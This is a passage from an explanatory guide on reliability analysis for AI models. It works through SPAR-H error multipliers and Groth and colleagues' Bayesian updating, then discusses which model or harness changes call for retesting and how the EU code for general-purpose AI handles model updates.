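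The predictions came from the usual multipliers. In the hardest tube-rupture scenario, time was barely adequate (10), stress was high (2), the task was moderately complex (2) and the procedures were poor (5), which multiply to 200. With a baseline of 0.001, the plain formula gives 20%. SPAR-H uses a different formula when three or more factors are harmful:

error probability = (baseline × multiplier) / (baseline × (multiplier − 1) + 1)

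This gives 16.7%, and the result can never exceed 100%. The formula is equivalent to treating the combined multiplier as an odds ratio. For GLM 4.7 at 200,000 tokens, it would have predicted 66%, while plain multiplication predicted an impossible 161%. The observed rate was 47%.

Groth and colleagues gave each prediction the weight of half an error. A prediction of 16.7% thus counted as half an error in three attempts, and a prediction of 0.1% as half an error in 500. They then added the crews' results:

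| Scenario | SPAR-H prediction | Crews that failed | Updated estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of feedwater | 0.1% | 0 of 4 | 0.099% |
| Complicated tube rupture, no time limit | 16.7% | 1 of 4 | 21.4% |
| Complicated tube rupture, 40-minute limit | 16.7% | 3 of 4 | 50% |
| Loss of cooling water to the pumps | 100% | 4 of 4 | about 100% |
| Basic tube rupture | 0.01% | 0 of 3 | 0.01% |

For the complicated tube rupture without a time limit, the calculation is (0.5 + 1) / (3 + 4) = 21.4%. The definition of failure affected the estimate more than the update did. With a 40-minute limit, two more crews counted as failing and the estimate rose to 50%.

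Groth and colleagues conclude that the data agreed with SPAR-H in the other three scenarios and made its numbers more credible. For the two easy scenarios, the data support this only weakly. If the true error rate for the loss of feedwater were 10%, a hundred times the prediction, all four crews would still have succeeded about two times in three. The starting estimate would also have changed little if one of the four crews had failed, rising only from 0.1% to 0.3%. Groth and colleagues acknowledge that their method responds weakly to sparse data on rare errors and recommend comparing other starting distributions.

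An analyst of AI models can use the method and avoid both problems. Language models can answer thousands of questions, whereas a simulator study has four crews. The analyst can also base the old figure's weight on how much multipliers have varied between models, as the 0.7 does, instead of fixing it at half an error. Groth and colleagues updated the total error probability for four of SPAR-H's 19,440 combinations of factors, so their results don't show which multiplier was wrong. Tests that vary one condition at a time would show which one it was.

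### Changes that should trigger a test

New weights are the clearest reason to test again, whether they come from a successor model, a different model size or a different vendor. A change in the default reasoning setting is also a reason to test, even if the weights stay the same.

A developer's advice can also help predict whether effects will change. *Prompt Migration* (2025), which describes how a company moved its search product to newer models, quotes OpenAI's guide to GPT-4.1. OpenAI warns there that prompts written for other models may not work immediately, because GPT-4.1 follows instructions more closely and infers unstated rules less readily. An operator whose prompts depend on unstated rules should expect the prompts' effects to change. The company responded by building a set of tests for future moves.

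A test is also needed after changes to the harness, such as new tools, new standing instructions or a new way of storing an agent's memory. It may also be needed when the model is replaced but the memory is kept. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026), an agent's stored state influenced a Gemma model noticeably but had little effect on a GLM model, so the effect of memory measured on one would be a poor estimate for the other.

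The analyst should also test when the condition goes beyond the range of the old experiment, for example when users begin to send documents twice as long as any in the test set. If users send long documents more often but the lengths stay within the tested range, reweighting the existing figures is enough. For unannounced changes, a cheap automatic monitor can show when to run the fixed test set.

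### What the EU code requires after an update

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out what developers who sign it should do about systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, signatories run lighter tests at suitable trigger points during development and a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market. They repeat the full assessment before updating the Model Report, which records the results.

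The code makes exceptions for models that resemble one already assessed. Developers normally need independent outside evaluators, but they can claim an exemption if the new model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Kris Yotam's wiki). The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* describes a similar exception to the duty to publish summaries. The template for a company's safety framework from the evaluation group METR (2025) has a separate heading for such models.

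The exemption is a form of transport, since it allows developers to use evidence about one model in place of evidence about another. Developers establish similarity partly by comparing benchmark scores, which mostly reflect the baseline error rate. But models with the same baseline can respond very differently to a condition, as GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next did to length. A stronger case for similarity would include a few bridging tests under the conditions most likely to cause harm.

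These duties fall on the developer and concern systemic risks. A hospital or bank that uses the model can't assume anyone has repeated the tests for its own documents, prompts and tools. It could ask for the results of such tests in its contract with the supplier, or run them itself during the notice period before the old model is retired.
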